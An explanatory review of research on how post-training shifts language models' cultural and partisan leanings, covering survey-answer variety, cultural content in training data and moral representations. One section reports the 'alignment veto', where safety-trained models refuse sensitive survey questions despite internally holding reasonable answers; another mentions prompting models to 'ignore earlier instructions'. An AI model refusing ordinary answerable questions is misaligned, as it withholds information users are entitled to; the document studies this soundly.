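Liu and colleagues also trained 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring them back to 0.5. A second round of fine-tuning on data that was 40% to 60% Democratic succeeded for every version. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no data mixture restored the balance.

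Fine-tuning that addresses the same questions might therefore remove a lean from pretraining, while preference training or reinforcement learning might leave it in place. This experiment is an imperfect guide to pretraining, because its leans came from a narrow round of fine-tuning rather than billions of words of ordinary text.

Post-training data can also pass on a model's leanings even when it contains no opinions. The team had models with partisan or other leanings answer questions on common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models took on some of their teachers' leanings. The average gap between models with opposite teachers was 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers. The effect was small, but it appeared when the teacher and student models came from different developers. A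 regional developer that fine-tunes on the outputs of another company's model could therefore import some of that model's values.

### What post-training data contains

Post-training is unlikely to strengthen a cultural shift if its data rarely deals with culture. Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural content in post-training prompts than in pretraining documents, although the share was higher in preference data than in instruction data. They attribute the decline to the growing share of technical subjects. Mathematics accounted for less than 0.1% of the pretraining sample, 42% of the instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data.

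But the share of cultural content also fell within each subject:

| Subject | Pretraining | Instructions | Preferences | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| General | 74% | 28% | 30% | 8% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |

If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining data, its share of cultural content would be about 26% instead of 12%. That is still far below the 65% in the pretraining data, so the different mix of subjects explains only part of the drop. Some of the rest may come from labelling whole documents in the pretraining data but only prompts in the post-training data.

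Developers can choose post-training data with more cultural content. The Aya Dataset, which a large multilingual community wrote, is 68% cultural content. When Sahu and colleagues gave a small multilingual model extra training on cultural examples selected from ordinary instruction data, its accuracy on a test of social norms rose by only 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5.0. In a separate experiment, they kept all the instruction data and added labels for culture, place, subject and task. This raised accuracy on the norms test by 8.0 points compared with the same training without labels.

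The team warns that models may forget cultural knowledge during technical training. However, data that rarely touches on culture also contains few examples that directly contradict what a model learned in pretraining. General instruction data such as WildChat and Alpaca can still change a model's stance, so a shift may not survive even when later training data has little cultural content.

### Loss of variety

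Ziaei measured how much the variety of survey answers changes from stage to stage. The models answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, including where they stood on the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The measure was

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

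which Ziaei calculated for each country and question and then averaged. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated respondents differ from one another as much as real ones do. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Stage | Exact match | Spread, all countries | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
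|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO model, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread, and the later stages hardly restored it. Fine-tuning also opened a gap between the Western countries and the others. The base model had no such gap, which suggests that the cause was fine-tuning rather than a shortage of African and Asian text in pretraining, although equal spread does not prove that the base model knew all the countries equally well. Someone who tested only the finished model might wrongly blame the pretraining data. The gap was small or absent in Qwen 3.5 9B, so it does not affect every model.

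Some of the lost variety was probably noise, because the base model's answers varied more than people's and its average error was larger than the later versions'. But the loss was not all noise, since the base model's answer distributions were closer overall to the human ones than any other tested model's.

We would also expect a ratio below 1 from a model that gives its single best guess for each description. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would have a ratio of about 0.31. After training on survey answers, the model's ratio fell below that for Nigeria (0.11), Ethiopia (0.16) and Kenya (0.25), which suggests that it missed differences between respondents that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

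This ratio measures disagreement within countries, although the paper's title refers to cross-cultural variance. If a model gave one answer for every Nigerian and another for every German, its ratio would be zero. The clearest loss of differences between countries came on the question of whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. On the ten-point scale, where 1 means "never", people's answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o also gave the same answer every time. Many developers would want "never" as the default answer, but it poorly predicts what Kenyans told the survey.

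### Answers that models withhold

A model may also refuse to answer a question even though its internal states contain a reasonable estimate of public opinion. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) call this the "alignment veto" in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They focused on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

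When a model refused to answer, the team calculated an average answer from the probabilities the model had given to the possible answers at the start of its reply. They then used the partial-credit formula to score this hidden answer from 0 to 1 against the national average.

On the 29 sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the models' open answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with alignment training.

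The gap is small and may partly reflect the different mix of questions in each average. The models often refused questions about homosexuality, which they answered fairly accurately when they did respond, but readily gave inaccurate answers about gender equality. The difference in average scores also disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. The results are therefore better evidence that models can retain knowledge about questions they refuse to answer than that refused answers are generally more accurate.

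Changes between training stages support that interpretation. OLMo-3 32B's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% after supervised fine-tuning to 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning. The score of its open answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Zahraei and colleagues could also raise or lower the refusal rate by changing a model's internal states. When they suppressed the pattern associated with refusing, the model gave the answer its probabilities had indicated.

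The team classified 11 of the 29 questions as suppressed, 9 as answered readily but inaccurately, and 9 as answered well. Asking how an average person from the country would respond reduced refusals and brought the average answers closer to the survey results. But it also made the answers less varied, and their full distribution moved slightly further from the human one. The team expects that only better training data will help with the nine questions answered inaccurately.

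### Whether other views can still be elicited

Post-training can also make a model less able to express views other than its default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each dilemma offered two actions, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of every dimension.

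The models soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side. By the end, there were almost no questions on which Llama-3.1 could take either side when instructed. The same decline appeared with DPO and reinforcement learning, and on topics left out of training. It came later when the models wrote freely instead of choosing an option, so a view may seem lost in a multiple-choice survey while the model can still argue for it.

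The models were mostly failing to recognise which action matched the requested view, rather than recognising it and refusing to choose it. Dierking and colleagues then gave the final Llama models a little training in matching actions to views. The models' success at both recognising and following the two sides rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. This fast recovery suggests that the models still had the knowledge, although the new exercises resembled the test and may have retaught some of it.

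Prompts recovered less in Liu and colleagues' partisan models. Some of these models had learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones later. When told to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, they switched on only 2% of the questions, compared with 39% for models that had started neutral before becoming Democratic. Partly reversing the last stage of training brought back the Republican answer on 59% of the questions, but this is unsurprising because the reversal moves the model towards its earlier state.

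Both experiments used training data that strongly favoured one side. Commercial post-training combines many aims, so it may narrow a model's range of views much less.

### Moral distinctions in base models

Post-training clearly changes which values a model expresses, but models can distinguish between moral concerns before it begins. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

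Researchers recorded each model's internal states as it read short scenarios about each moral concern, such as care or fairness. To get a direction for each concern, they took the average state for scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five concerns, posts about a concern scored higher on its direction than other posts did.

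The separation was sometimes weak, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and the team reported the layer of each model where it was greatest. Post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, it changed none by more than 0.14.

Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral distinctions that already exist in base models. A base model can make these distinctions without holding particular values, since it has to recognise loyalty both to praise it and to dismiss it. The study did not compare models with known differences in data mixture, but its method could help do so because it does not require a base model to answer questions.

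### What a comparison of finished models can miss

If researchers compare only finished chat models, they may underestimate the effect of pretraining data or credit it with an effect of post-training. Suppose that extra Arabic text brings a base model 8 points closer to Egyptian opinion, and that standard post-training reduces the difference to 2 points. Suppose also that post-training on regional instructions adds 5 points to any model's score. The finished models might then score as follows:

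| Pretraining mixture | Standard post-training | Regional post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 55 |
| More Arabic | 52 | 57 |

A regional developer usually changes both the pretraining text and the post-training instructions. Its model would differ from a standard one by 7 points, but only 2 of those points would come from the pretraining mixture. Comparing the two models with standard post-training would isolate those 2 points, but would not show that the shift was 8 points before post-training. Researchers need all four finished models and the two base models to see both effects.

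Refusals can also hide differences, so regional models that fit their populations no better than global ones may have learned more than their answers show. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, refused sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones, the largest difference in Zahraei and colleagues' study. A survey that scores only the model's answers would leave out many of the questions on which Arabic text might have made the most difference.

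One result in the same study hints that some effects of regional training persist. When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical responses for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. For ALLaM-7B, the figure was only 22.6%. The researchers suggest that its Arabic training helped it distinguish between the countries, but its post-training also differed from that of the other models.
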